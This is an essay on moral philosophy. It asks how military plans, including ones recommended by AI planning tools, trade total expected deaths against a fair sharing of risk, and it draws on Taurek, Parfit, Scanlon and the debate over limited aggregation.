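# Saving the most lives and sharing risk fairly when choosing war plans

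## Three plans and the question they raise

A commander who plans a military operation decides, among other things, who will be in danger. Two plans with the same aim can differ in how many people they are likely to kill and in which people. One may spread a modest risk over a whole force, while another puts nearly all the risk on a single unit or shifts it from the soldiers to the people of a town. Philosophers of risk ask when reducing the total number of deaths justifies putting some people in greater danger. Just war theory, the tradition of thought about when war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it, deals with the same problem for soldiers and civilians. The problem has recently taken a practical form because armed forces have begun to test AI systems that draft military plans and recommend one.

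### The plans and their numbers

In a hypothetical case, a force of 1,000 soldiers, divided into ten companies of 100, must hold a line against an attack. Its staff has three plans.

| Plan | Who is in danger | Risk of death for each | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All 1,000 soldiers | 6% | 60 |
| B | One company of 100 soldiers | 40% | 40 |
| C | 5,000 inhabitants of a nearby town | 0.6% | 30 |

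Plan A might place every company in an even line. Plan B might send one company to an exposed ridge, where it breaks up the attack before anyone else comes under fire. Plan C might rely on long-range guns, some of whose shells stray into the town. These examples are only meant to make the numbers easier to remember, but it matters that nobody in any of the plans aims at the townspeople.

The case is simpler than a real battle. All three plans are equally likely to succeed, so the commander cannot favour one because it is more likely to hold the line. The cause is just, which removes the objection that the soldiers should not be fighting. Civilians face no risk under plan A or plan B, the risk estimates are accurate, and the count leaves out enemy soldiers. The deaths are also independent, so one person's death does not change the chance of another's. Equal success is probably the most artificial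 of these assumptions, since a company that loses 40% of its strength may well fail to hold the ridge. Without it, though, someone could prefer plan A only because it was more likely to hold the line.

In military language each plan is a *course of action*: a proposed way of carrying out a military task, which a commander may adopt, change or reject. A plan's *expected deaths* are the sum of every affected person's probability of being killed under it. Write p₁ for the first person's probability, p₂ for the second's, and so on up to the last of n people. Then

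expected deaths = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Together, the three plans could affect 6,000 people, so n is 6,000 and many of the terms are zero. The sum is 1,000 × 0.06 = 60 for plan A, 100 × 0.4 = 40 for plan B, and 5,000 × 0.006 = 30 for plan C.

These figures are averages, and the actual toll would vary. Roughly nineteen times in twenty, plan A would kill between 45 and 75 people, plan B between 30 and 50, and plan C between 19 and 41. These ranges depend on the assumption of independence, but the averages would hold without it. If plan C instead carried a 0.6% chance of a single explosion that killed everyone in the town, and otherwise killed nobody, its expected deaths would still be 30. Independence rules out that kind of all-or-nothing gamble. Under plan C as described, each inhabitant's risk of dying is only about 1 in 167, but somebody will almost certainly die, because the chance that all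 5,000 survive is less than one in ten trillion. Nobody can tell beforehand who will die.

A plan's *risk profile* is the list of each person's probability of being killed. Adding up the list gives the expected deaths but loses the information about who bears how much risk. If a variant of plan B, not open to this commander, gave all 1,000 soldiers a 4% risk, it would also have 40 expected deaths. A planner who looked only at the total would have no reason to prefer it to plan B, even though it would cut the risk to a soldier on the ridge to a tenth.

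*Concentrated risk* is risk that falls mostly on a small share of the people a plan could affect. Plan B is an example, since 100 people out of 6,000 bear all of the risk. Plan C instead spreads a small risk over most of the people counted, and if something is wrong with it, the problem is who those people are.

Moving from plan A to plan B lowers the force's expected deaths from 60 to 40, but all 40 are in the 100-soldier company on the ridge. That company's expected deaths rise from 6 to 40, while the total for the other nine companies falls from 54 to zero. The risk of death rises by 34 percentage points for each soldier on the ridge and falls by 6 points for each of the other 900.

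### Why the question arises for AI planners

An AI planner told to minimise deaths recommends plan C, or plan B if the commander excludes plan C. It ranks plan A last. An *override* is a commander's decision to reject the recommended plan and adopt another.

Human staffs also work with totals. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired US Army major, advises planners to sort dangers into risks to the mission and risks to the force, weight the mission more heavily, and pick the course of action with the least "aggregate risk". The method ranks the three plans in the same order as the AI planner, though partly for a different reason. The plans carry equal risk to the mission, so the ranking depends on risk to the force, which Brender defines as whatever removes friendly troops and equipment, and Plan C removes none. The method would include the townspeople's safety only if someone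 had made it a constraint on the operation, and it has no step for considering which soldiers bear the danger.

Software makes the question more pressing because it can search many more plans, much faster. The US Air Force tested several AI planning tools in a simulated battle in Las Vegas in 2025. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. Human operators typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable. Richards and Arrington (2026) add in *The Machine Staff* that the vendor of the best tool had cleaned up the data before the software was given the problem, and that the experiment was a two-week sprint. They describe a viable plan as one that could work within limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force, so a plan like B could score as well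 on that measure as a plan like A.

Other designs also choose among the plans. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a system that generates candidate plans and war-games them against the enemy's most likely move. The system then compares the plans on measures such as probability of success and estimated damage, and recommends one to the commander. These measures rate each plan as a whole, so the quantity the planner minimises can easily leave out how the plan divides its losses.

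Officially, a person still makes the final decision. The US military's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, uses AI agents to scan intelligence and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War promises in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that commanders will "remain in charge of every decision". They can therefore override the agents, and they need to know when they would have good reason to. Fairness is a plausible reason. Simpson points out in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making* that a plan no human staff would have drawn up almost always moves danger from some soldiers to others, often without the soldiers seeing it.

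### Complaints, wrongs and the right choice

A *complaint* is a person's reason, on their own behalf, to object to a plan when an available alternative would be better for them. A soldier in the ridge company has a complaint against plan B because plan A would cut the risk from 40% to 6%, and a larger one because plan C would eliminate the risk. A soldier in one of the other nine companies has a complaint against plan A but none against plan B, which leaves them perfectly safe. An inhabitant of the town has a complaint against plan C, since both alternatives would leave the town alone.

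A complaint in this sense must also be one that people make "on their own behalf". An officer in one of the safe companies may find plan B shameful, and may be right, but that objection is not a complaint because it does not concern anything the plan does to the officer.

Someone has a complaint against every plan on the list, so a complaint alone cannot rule a plan out, or the commander would have nothing left to choose. One obvious way to handle the complaints is *aggregation*, which means adding together the harms or complaints of different people to decide what to do. A total of expected deaths is an aggregate of this kind. Aggregation favours plan B over plan A because plan B prevents 54 expected deaths across nine companies and adds 34 in one. But if one soldier from the ridge is compared with one from another company, the first loses 34 percentage points of safety under plan B while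 the second gains 6. Much of the dispute is about whether this one-to-one comparison should carry any weight.

Three questions are easy to confuse here: which plan has the best outcome, whether a plan wrongs anyone, and whether a plan that wrongs someone is still the right one to choose.

If only deaths matter in judging outcomes, plan C has the best outcome and plan A the worst. Someone who thinks an uneven spread of danger makes an outcome worse in itself would also need to look at the plans' risk profiles, but would still be ranking outcomes.

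Wronging someone means failing to give that particular person what they are owed. This differs from harming them and from bringing about a worse outcome. Under plan A about sixty soldiers die, which is as serious a harm as there is, but the commander may have given each of them exactly what a commander owes a soldier. A wrong is also done to a particular person, who can demand an explanation or an apology that a bystander with the same opinion of the plan could not.

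A choice can wrong someone and still be right overall, or be wrong overall without wronging anyone. Suppose a man whose passenger is bleeding to death takes a stranger's parked car without asking and drives to the hospital. Few people would say that he should have let the passenger die. The owner still has a grievance, and the driver owes at least an explanation and the cost of any damage. On a natural reading, he wronged the owner but did the right thing. Now suppose a company of 100 volunteers, knowing the odds, to hold a ridge at a 40% risk of death each, when remotely operated guns could hold it just as well. A commander who accepts the offer chooses badly, because he needlessly sacrifices forty lives in expectation, but it is much less clear that he wrongs the volunteers.

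Given this distinction, plan B might wrong the soldiers on the ridge and still be the plan the commander should adopt, because it saves 20 lives. The commander would then owe the company something afterwards, such as a candid account of why it went to the ridge, or an exemption from the next dangerous task. Alternatively, plan B may not wrong the soldiers at all, and they may only be unlucky to be on the ridge.

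A commander who wants to override the planner because its plan wrongs someone must therefore show that it does, and that the wrong is serious enough to justify the additional expected deaths from avoiding it. A 40% risk does not by itself show that the plan wrongs anyone. Rejecting plan B for plan A adds 20 expected deaths. Rejecting plan C adds 10 if the commander chooses plan B instead and 30 if the commander chooses plan A. Each override also puts at risk people who would have been safe under the rejected plan, and they have complaints of their own.

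## Whether the number of deaths counts at all

The 20 additional expected deaths under plan A are a reason to keep plan B only if the number of deaths matters in itself. Most people assume it does. Taurek (1977) argued in *Should the Numbers Count?* that it does not, and philosophers still disagree about whether and where his argument goes wrong.

### David and the five

Taurek borrowed his case from the philosopher Philippa Foot. Someone owns a supply of a life-saving drug, and six people will die without it. One of them, David, needs all of it, while each of the other five needs only a fifth. Taurek held that, other things being equal, the owner has no duty to save the five. He was setting aside promises, contracts, professional duties and special facts about the people, such as David being close to discovering a wonder drug.

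Suppose the drug's owner knows and likes David, and the five are strangers. Many people think the owner may then save David. But Taurek argued that if five deaths were bad enough to create a duty, liking someone could hardly cancel it. He contrasted the owner with an army doctor who holds the last of the army's supply of the drug and must choose between five soldiers and a foreigner the doctor happens to like. The doctor has a duty to the soldiers, and nobody thinks a personal preference would remove it. If liking David is enough to permit the owner to save him, the owner probably never had a duty to save the five.

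Some people will answer that the owner must save the five strangers, however likeable David is. To answer them, Taurek changed the case so that David owns the drug. Surely David may drink it. The five have no claim on it, and they would be murderers if they killed him by taking it. Taurek then reasoned that if David may save himself, another owner may side with David and save him. *Taurek’s Three Arguments*, a set of course notes, calls this the "accomplice" argument because it assumes that if people may do something for themselves, others may help them do it.

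If someone told David to give up the drug because five deaths are worse than one, he could reply, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and each of the five could say the same of theirs. Taurek's case against counting lives comes down to these steps:

1. A death matters to a rescuer because of what the person who dies loses.
2. Each of the five would lose as much as David would, and none of them would lose more because the other four die too.
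3. Nobody suffers all five losses together.
4. So saving the five does not spare anyone a greater loss than the one David would suffer.
5. So, special obligations apart, a rescuer has no duty to save the five.

If a fire threatened five objects in one room and one in another, all equally valuable to him, Taurek would save the five, because together they were worth five times as much. He thought it a mistake to treat people this way. He also thought that pain, like death, does not add up across people, since no one in a crowd of people with minor headaches has a migraine.

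Taurek would toss a coin if he had no special concern for any of the six, giving each person a 50% chance. He would do the same with fifty people on one side and one on the other. Many readers have taken him to mean that a rescuer must toss a coin, but Doggett, in *What Is Wrong with Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, and Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, think he didn't mean this. On their reading, a rescuer may save either group outright, and tossing a coin is only the best way to express equal concern. Muñoz adds that the rescuer must save somebody, and must not save just one of the five when the same drug would save them all.

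### Whom the doctor wrongs

Ten years before Taurek, Elizabeth Anscombe raised a narrower doubt about Foot's case in a short note called "Who Is Wronged?" Munoz-Dardé (2005) quotes its central passage in *The Distribution of Numbers and the Comprehensiveness of Reasons*. If the doctor leaves the drug unused, everyone who needed it can complain. But if the doctor gives all of it to the one patient, none of the five can say "You owed it to me", because the doctor did not owe it to anyone in particular. They could demand only that the drug go to someone who needed it, and it did. Anscombe concluded that the doctor wrongs none of them.

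Anscombe did not go as far as Taurek. As Muñoz notes, she accepted that a rescuer could have an intelligible reason to save the larger group, but denied that the rescuer must do so. Munoz-Dardé builds on this difference between a reason that makes a choice understandable and a conclusive reason, which settles what to do.

Anscombe also asked what injury the doctor had done if nobody was wronged. Someone who thinks outcomes matter can answer that the doctor let four more people die than necessary. The doctor may have chosen badly without wronging anyone, like the commander who accepts 100 volunteers who aren't needed. So even if Anscombe is right that none of the five patients was wronged, the numbers may still matter.

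### Replies to Taurek

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, rejected the step from what David may do for himself to what a third party may do for David. Most people think they may give some priority to their own lives, but this is permission to save *oneself* at others' expense, so it does not extend to a third party who would lose nothing either way. Many people also believe that a man may keep his own arm even if giving it up would save a stranger's life. On Taurek's principle, a third party could then save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. Taurek accepted this result, but Parfit could think of nobody else who would.

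Parfit gave a similar answer about friendship. If the owner merely likes David, few people would think that justifies letting five strangers die. If the owner loves David, losing him would be terrible, and that may explain why the owner is permitted to save him instead of the five. A rescuer with nothing to lose could still have a duty to save the five.

Parfit also thought Taurek had misunderstood what it means to add up suffering. Someone who has fifty headaches over a year suffers more than someone who has one, although they never feel all fifty at once. Parfit saw no reason why suffering could be added up across times but not across people. This reply is good but perhaps not decisive. A person who has had fifty headaches can look back and mind having had so many, but nobody can do that when fifty people have one headache each, and Taurek could say that this is the difference he cares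 about.

Taurek had said that a policy of saving the larger group fails to show equal concern for everyone. Parfit's best-known reply was "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz thinks neither man can win the argument by appealing to equality, and compares their views to voting rules. Under majority rule the larger side wins, but under unanimity rule a single voter can block a change, so five votes against one do not decide the outcome, much as five lives against one do not decide whom to save for Taurek. Both rules treat voters as equals, in that swapping two voters' names would never change the result. Muñoz finds Taurek's view close to incredible, but he seems right that equality alone cannot decide between it and Parfit's.

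Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the larger group without adding anything up. *Saving the Greatest Number* (Brooks 2002) sets out the dispute with two sinking boats, one carrying A and the other carrying B and C. If only A and B were in danger, the rescuer could go to either boat. If the rescuer may still go to either when C is also in danger, C can complain that her life has made no difference, whereas A's and B's lives have each counted against the other. To give C's life the same importance, the rescuer must let it break the tie. Scanlon's general theory tests moral principles by the objections that individuals can raise, so what matters for him is that C makes this complaint on her own, not jointly with B.

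Otsuka objected, in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (2000), that the tie-breaker combines claims after all. Compared one at a time, B's claim and C's claim each tie with A's. The second boat wins only when the rescuer puts C's claim together with B's. Munoz-Dardé makes a related point on Anscombe's behalf. C's need does count, because it is a reason to help and C could complain if the rescuer helped nobody. Insisting that it must also make the choice different from one between A and B alone assumes that numbers matter, which was the point in dispute. She also reports that Scanlon himself worried about larger groups. If 100 people are in one boat and 101 in the other, it is hard to see how the last person could break a tie unless the rescuer first weighs 100 lives against 100.

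Otsuka's objection shows that the tie-breaker argument will not persuade someone who refuses to combine claims, and anyone willing to combine them does not need the argument. The objection does not show that combining claims is wrong.

### Whether the view leads to inconsistent choices

Otsuka himself rejects Taurek's conclusion, but for a different reason. In his *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a doctor has three pills. For three of the patients, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. For the fourth, one pill restores one arm, two pills restore both arms, and three pills restore both arms and a leg.

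Suppose the doctor refuses to add up benefits to different people, but thinks a larger benefit to one person should come before a smaller benefit to another. If all three pills are set aside for the fourth patient, the doctor should move one to somebody else, because it will then restore two limbs instead of one. The same reasoning applies to the second and third pills, until each of the other three patients has one. But the fourth patient could have regained three limbs with all three pills, and nobody else regains more than two. Since the doctor compares people only in pairs, all three pills should go back to the fourth patient. For every option, there is another the doctor should prefer, so the doctor cannot settle on any of them.

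It is not clear that this objection applies to Taurek. Muñoz (2022) points out in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value* that Otsuka's cycle depends on the rule that preventing a larger harm to one person takes priority over preventing a smaller harm to another. Taurek rejected that rule when he allowed a rescuer to save a stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life. The cycle is a bigger problem for people who refuse to add up harms but still compare them person by person. Otsuka also admits that common-sense views about adding up harms can run into a different cycle, though he thinks that one may be easier to fix.

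There is another problem that Taurek cannot avoid. *Transitivity* is the principle that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. Muñoz tests it with a drug that can save Aaron and Alex, who need half a dose each, or Betty, who needs a full dose. Give each outcome a list of scores for Aaron, Alex and Betty, in that order, with 1 for surviving and 0 for dying:

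- saving Aaron alone: (1, 0, 0)
- saving Aaron and Alex: (1, 1, 0)
- saving Betty: (0, 0, 1)

Saving Aaron and Alex is better than saving Aaron alone, since it is better for Alex and worse for nobody. But Taurek has to treat saving Betty as neither better nor worse than either of these options. If such ties were transitive, saving Aaron alone would be as good as saving both, which is false.

Some of Taurek's defenders reply that saving Aaron alone wastes half the drug, so it is worse than saving Betty and the tie disappears. Muñoz answers with a longer list of options, where all three outcomes he compares involve waste. He concludes that Taurek must give up transitivity and can reasonably do so. On the rule Muñoz suggests, one outcome is better than another only if it raises somebody's score and lowers nobody's. People already reason this way about less serious things. Someone may have no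 preference between coffee and tea, prefer a slightly nicer coffee to the first, and still have no preference between the nicer coffee and the tea.

The same pattern appears among the war plans if the scores are chances of survival. A plan that gave all 1,000 soldiers a 4% risk of death would be better for each of them than plan A. Yet neither that plan nor plan A would be better or worse than plan B, which is safest for 900 soldiers and most dangerous for the other 100.

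The view becomes hard to believe when the numbers are large. Muñoz observes that a slightly nicer coffee may not be better than the tea, but that enough improvements would make it better. On Taurek's view, though, no number of additional survivors alongside Aaron could make it better to save them than to save Betty. Muñoz describes a milder version on which it is better to save the larger group if the difference in size is big enough. *Counting Years of Life* (2026) tries to keep the spirit of Taurek's argument by looking instead at how many years each person can expect to live, which would make little difference among soldiers of similar age.

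### Three ways to choose between one and five

Someone who doubts that we should simply save the larger group could still give it better odds than a coin toss would. Saunders (2009) defends a lottery that does this in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*. Suppose David needs all of a drug and five other people need only a fifth each. One way to run the lottery is to draw one of the six names from a hat. If David is drawn, he gets the whole drug. If one of the five is drawn, that person takes a fifth and the other four can share the rest.

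| Procedure | David's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| Weighted lottery | 17% | 83% | 1.7 |

The gap in expected deaths between the two lotteries widens as the larger group grows. With one person against n others, a coin toss has (n + 1)/2 expected deaths, and the weighted lottery has 2n/(n + 1). With fifty against one, the figures are 25.5 for the coin and just under 2 for the weighted lottery. However large the bigger group is, the weighted lottery adds less than one expected death compared with simply saving that group, which is a fairly small increase for giving David a chance. But when fifty are against one, about one draw in 51 would save the one person and leave the fifty to die.

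*Don't Count on Taurek* notes that Taurek rejected any duty to favour the larger group, even by giving it better odds. Parfit saw some reason to toss a coin but thought the additional deaths outweighed it. He granted that David is unlucky to be outnumbered and that this is in a way unfair, but a coin toss can only move the bad luck to somebody else.

### The coastguard and the army

Taurek allowed that in one case a rescuer may well have a duty to save the larger group. A volcano erupts on an island with many people at its north end and a handful in the south, and the only coastguard ship is midway between them. Following Taurek's argument, the captain tosses a coin and then sails south, which outrages the press.

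He explains that the captain does not own the ship. The islanders all have an equal claim to its use, so the captain must follow a policy they could all have accepted in advance. Suppose 90 of the 100 islanders will be in the larger group when the volcano erupts, but none of them knows in advance where they will be. A policy of saving the larger group then gives each islander a 90% chance of rescue, while a coin toss gives each a 50% chance. The size of the groups matters here only because it affects each person's own chances, so nobody has to agree that many deaths are worse than a few.

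This fails if people know in advance where they will be. People in the south can see that the ship will always sail north and that they are paying for something much less useful to them. Taurek thought they could reasonably insist on an equal chance of rescue, a smaller contribution or some other compensation. Parfit agreed that charging them the full price would be unfair, but he thought the northerners should pay the southerners' share and the ship should still sail north.

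An army resembles the coastguard in some ways. A commander controls public resources, owes the soldiers a justification, and may not favour a company just because it includes friends. If the soldiers had to agree on a policy before anyone knew which of ten equally likely companies would go to the ridge, plan B would give each soldier a one-in-ten chance of a 40% risk, or 4% overall, compared with 6% under plan A. Every soldier would therefore have a selfish reason to accept plan B, and Taurek could not object that choosing it meant counting lives.

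The case is different if one company has trained for mountain fighting and everyone knows it will get the ridge. Its soldiers are in the same position as the southerners, since the policy raises their risk from 6% to 40%. An AI planner that always picks the unit best suited to a task could easily create this situation. Whether the army could answer the soldiers' objection by drawing lots is a separate question about how soldiers should share danger.

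The comparison is also imperfect when nobody knows who will be chosen. Islanders buy a rescue ship to save themselves, but an army exists mainly to protect other people, and a conscript may never have agreed to join it. A commander also orders the company onto the ridge, while the captain fails to reach the people in the south. An argument about whom to rescue may not cover everything commanders owe the people they command.

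Muñoz discusses a military case from Hsieh, Strudler and Wasserman. A commander can get armour to only one of two outposts under fire, one held by a single soldier and the other by five, and anyone without it will die. Hsieh and his colleagues argue that the commander has a duty to rescue the soldiers equally, and comes closest to doing so by sending the armour to the five. Muñoz doubts that equality supports this. On one standard measure, which adds up the differences between every pair of people, inequality is the same whichever outpost gets the armour. He thinks they are really defending a duty to spread protection as widely as possible. That duty seems to favour sharing protection out when it can go to everyone, so it might support plan A, which gives every soldier the same protection, over a plan that gives complete safety to 900 and leaves 100 in great danger.

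### What follows for plans A and B

If Taurek's argument is right, the commander may reject plan B. Plan A is better for each soldier on the ridge and plan B is better for each of the other 900, so neither plan is better for everyone. If the numbers do not count, the commander is not obliged to choose plan B just because plan A is expected to cause 20 more deaths.

His reason for tossing a coin may even favour plan A. A coin toss between the plans would leave each soldier on the ridge with a 23% risk and everyone else with 3%. Plan A gives them all the same risk, so a commander who wants to show equal concern can adopt it without tossing a coin.

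But the commander may also accept plan B. Taurek said he was not arguing that we should spare one person a greater pain, rather than many people a lesser one, just because that pain is greater. So he gives no reason to think that a soldier whose risk rises by 34 percentage points must take priority over soldiers whose risk falls by 6 points each. The soldiers on the ridge cannot rely on Anscombe's question either. If one of them says "You owed me the safer plan", a soldier from any other company could say the same, because plan B is safer for him. Showing that plan B wrongs the soldiers on the ridge would require a further claim about what a commander owes to each soldier. Taurek's argument allows for such a claim, because he sets special obligations aside, but he does not make one.

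Rejecting Taurek's view does not automatically justify plan B either. Kamm and Scanlon's tie-breaker works only when the people on both sides have equally strong claims. The claims here are unequal because each soldier on the ridge has nearly six times as much at stake as a soldier anywhere else on the line.

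## Contractualism and complaints weighed one by one

*Contractualism* holds that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject, on their own behalf, any principle that allows it. It is the best-known theory on which one large stake, such as that of a soldier on the ridge, can take priority over many small ones. Scanlon set it out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), but in *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025) he withdrew the part that would have helped the ridge company most.

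### Reasonable rejection

To test an order, a commander states a principle that would permit it, such as "a commander may send one company into extreme danger whenever this saves more soldiers elsewhere". The commander then asks how people in each position would fare under that principle and under the alternatives. The principle fails if any of them has sufficient reason to reject it, even after taking account of why others want it. If every principle that would permit the order fails, the order is wrong. Everson (2007), in *A Unified Moral Terrain?*, quotes Scanlon's description of the aim as finding principles that others who share this aim "could not reasonably reject".

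Scanlon uses "reasonably" to mean only that a person has sufficient reason to reject a principle, given what everyone else has at stake. A soldier who rejected every principle that put him in danger would be unreasonable, because the alternatives would endanger someone else.

Under contractualism, only individuals' own reasons count. A soldier may object that he would die, but not that his death would make the world worse. Nine soldiers also cannot pool their objections into one that is nine times as strong.

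Scanlon tests principles rather than single acts because people also care about what they can rely on. Parfit raised the case of Grey, who could donate an organ and lose a few years of life so that White would gain many more. If only those years counted, Grey would have to donate it. Scanlon answers that under such a rule nobody's organs would be secure, and White himself would lose the new one as soon as a third patient could gain more from it. This reply is weaker for soldiers, because they already live under a rule that lets commanders order them into danger.

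### The separateness of persons

The restriction to personal reasons rests on an older idea, the *separateness of persons*. Each person has their own life to lead, and a gain in one life does not make up for a loss in another. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, illustrates this with a family that could move to the city to get treatment for a child's painful disability. The child would lose friends and the countryside, but the parents can weigh those losses against the same child's later gains. If the losses would instead fall on a healthy sibling, the parents could not tell that sibling "you will be better off in the end."

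Steuwer traces the complaint to Richard Price, who wrote in 1758 that anyone who judges by total happiness must treat trade-offs between people like trade-offs within one life. They would have to regard a society in which many people are miserable but more are happy much as they regard one life with more good days than bad.

This does not yet show that adding up is a mistake. Steuwer points out that utilitarians, who judge acts by the total well-being they produce, know that humanity is not one giant person. They can agree that each person matters separately and still add up their well-being. To rule that out, one must also insist on *pairwise comparison*, which means weighing one person's complaint against one other person's, without adding complaints together. Someone who follows this rule chooses the option whose strongest individual complaint is weakest.

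### Jones in the transmitter room

Scanlon's best-known example seems to support pairwise comparison. Equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him agonising electric shocks. His colleagues can free him only by interrupting, for fifteen minutes, a World Cup broadcast that millions of people are watching. If they wait an hour for the match to end, his injuries will be no worse, but the shocks will continue until then.

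Suppose Jones's hour of agony is 100,000 times as bad as what one viewer would lose from the interruption. With five million viewers, their combined losses are fifty times his, so someone who adds them up would leave Jones where he is. A pairwise comparison favors freeing him, because his complaint is 100,000 times as strong as any single viewer's, however many people are watching. Most people think his colleagues should free him at once.

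Scanlon still thinks the station should interrupt the match to help the man, but he no longer explains this by a ban on adding up different people's claims. The station has led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and may even have charged them for it. But that assurance does not bind the station when keeping it means leaving a man in agony, so the viewers have no claims to add up. Their claims do count when the station schedules routine maintenance, so it should choose an hour when few of them are watching. Scanlon also thinks the man's pain takes priority over the enjoyment of strangers to whom no one has promised anything, because no one has to weigh a stranger's momentary enjoyment against another person's great pain.

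On this account, whether a small loss matters depends on its size, the decision being made, and the relationship between the people involved. Scanlon admits that this makes a loss's relevance partly a moral question, which weakens his claim to explain right and wrong in terms of something more basic.

### Letting the numbers back in

Strict pairwise comparison would require a rescuer to save one life rather than prevent a million people from becoming paralysed. It also gives no reason to save five lives rather than one. Scanlon now calls this view a mistake because it ignores the reasons of most of the people affected. He also accepts Otsuka's criticism of his own tie-breaking argument.

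Scanlon's new argument starts with four people, W, X, Y and Z, on one rock, and three, A, B and C, on another. W wants to reject a principle that lets a rescuer save the three. The reasons of A, B and C count against his doing so, but rejecting the principle would also save X, Y and Z, whose reasons balance theirs. Nothing then outweighs W's own reason to live, so he can reject the principle, and X, Y and Z can each argue the same way. A rescuer who saves the smaller group therefore wrongs every member of the larger one, which is Scanlon's answer to Anscombe's question about who is wronged.

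Scanlon acknowledges that this is a kind of adding up, but says it takes place within one person's deliberation, where people add reasons all the time. A father might stay at work if only his wife wanted his help, or if only his daughter wanted him to hear her practise, but go home because both do. A follower of Taurek may be unconvinced, since W is saved only because X, Y and Z are on his rock. *Numbers without aggregation* offers another argument, that the people whose lives are at stake have a claim to a say in the rescue. If each votes for their own survival, the larger group wins.

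Scanlon's argument applies only when the people affected face equally serious harms. To extend it to unequal harms, someone would have to work out, for example, how many cases of paralysis balance one death, and he knows of no satisfactory general account of such comparisons.

### When a smaller harm is relevant

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, compares two choices. In one, a rescuer can either save a person's life or prevent some number of people from becoming paralysed. In the other, the alternative is to prevent some number of mild headaches. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis would outweigh the death, but that no number of headaches would. *Limited aggregation* is the view that smaller harms may be added up against a larger one only if they are close enough to it in seriousness. Scanlon suggested something similar in 1998, calling such harms "relevant" to the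 larger one.

Kamm had already defended a principle of irrelevant utilities, on which some benefits are too small to consider when others have far more at stake. Rüger (2020), in *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution*, discusses Kamm's example of a rescuer who can either save Ann's life or save Bob's and also cure Carl's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives.

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, Voorhoeve (2014) proposes a more exact rule. Each person the rescuer could help has a claim, which is stronger the more the help would improve their life and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The rescuer adds up the relevant claims for each option, weighted by strength, and chooses the option with the largest sum.

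Rüger explains that Voorhoeve decides which claims are relevant by asking what people with the weaker claim would be allowed to do if the choice were theirs. Paralysis is relevant to death because a woman may save her own legs rather than a stranger's life, but a headache is not, because she may not let a stranger die to avoid one.

Some philosophers reject the distinction. O'Connor quotes Alastair Norcross, a utilitarian who accepted in 1997 that it would be permissible to kill an innocent person to prevent a large enough finite number of headaches.

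### Nine lives for 9,000 ankles

The difference matters for military planning. Suppose 9,000 soldiers are withdrawing and can take one of two routes. On the mountain track, every soldier will sprain an ankle, which will heal within two weeks and won't affect the fighting. The road is easy, but a squad of nine must stay behind to hold a bridge, and all nine will die.

An AI planner instructed to minimise casualties, which in military usage include the injured, would compare nine with 9,000 and recommend the road. Giving deaths more weight does not solve the problem, because for any finite weight the planner would still choose the nine deaths if the force were large enough. If one death counts as much as 500 sprains, the nine deaths equal 4,500 sprains and the planner still recommends the road. At 2,000 sprains per death, they equal 18,000 and it recommends the track, but with a force of 20,000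 it would go back to sacrificing the squad.

On the limited view, the commander should take the track, however large the force. No soldier may let a stranger die to avoid a sprained ankle, so the sprains are irrelevant. If 900 soldiers would instead each lose a leg to frostbite on the track, the numbers might matter, and the commander might be justified in holding the bridge. He could tell the squad that each of the 900 faced a loss that nobody has to accept to save a stranger's life.

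### Chains of harms and added people

A series of comparisons between harms of similar severity can link harms of very different severity. Suppose ten lost legs outweigh one death, and ten lost fingers outweigh one lost leg, but lost fingers are irrelevant when a life is at stake. A rescuer should then save ten people's legs rather than one life, a hundred people's fingers rather than the ten legs, and one life rather than the hundred fingers, so for every option there is another the rescuer should choose instead.

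A related problem is that a new option can change the verdict even if the rescuer does not choose it. When the choice is between saving ten legs and saving a hundred fingers, the verdict is to save the fingers. If the rescuer could also save a dying person instead, the fingers no longer count, and the verdict is to save the legs.

Kamm and Voorhoeve reply that the dying person's presence changes what the rescuer would be doing. It is disrespectful to let someone die in order to save fingers, but not in order to save enough legs. Tomlin, though a critic of the view, finds such replies convincing. He adds that even a utilitarian can face a circle of this kind, for example if one candidate for a prize would be devastated to lose to a particular rival. The circle does show that a planner cannot safely find the right plan by comparing options two at a time and discarding the losers.

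Tomlin's own cases are harder to answer. He noticed that "the strongest competing claim" can mean two things, and that both meanings cause problems when people on the same side face different harms. Rüger's versions of the cases involve harms to legs and fingers.

On one reading, a claim must be close in strength to the strongest claim that anybody has in order to count. Suppose a lifeboat crew is on its way to save a hundred people's fingers rather than ten people's legs, and learns that one of the hundred is also dying. The fingers are now irrelevant, and the ten legs outweigh the one death, so the crew must turn the boat round. It would have saved the dying person if it had not learned that they were dying.

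On the other reading, a claim counts only if it is close in strength to the strongest claim on the opposite side. Suppose saving ten people's legs only just outweighs saving one person's life. Now add one endangered finger to the dying person's side and a billion to the other. The single finger counts because the strongest claim against it is the loss of a leg, but the billion fingers are weighed against a death and so do not count. That one finger could tip the balance, and the rescuer would then save one life and one finger instead of ten people's legs and a billion fingers.

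Tomlin tried several repairs and feared that none could work. Rüger proposes a simpler rule. If one person has much more at stake than anyone whose interests conflict with theirs, the rescuer should help that person. Otherwise, the rescuer should do whatever is best in total, counting every harm. Under this rule, the lifeboat keeps its course and the billion fingers count.

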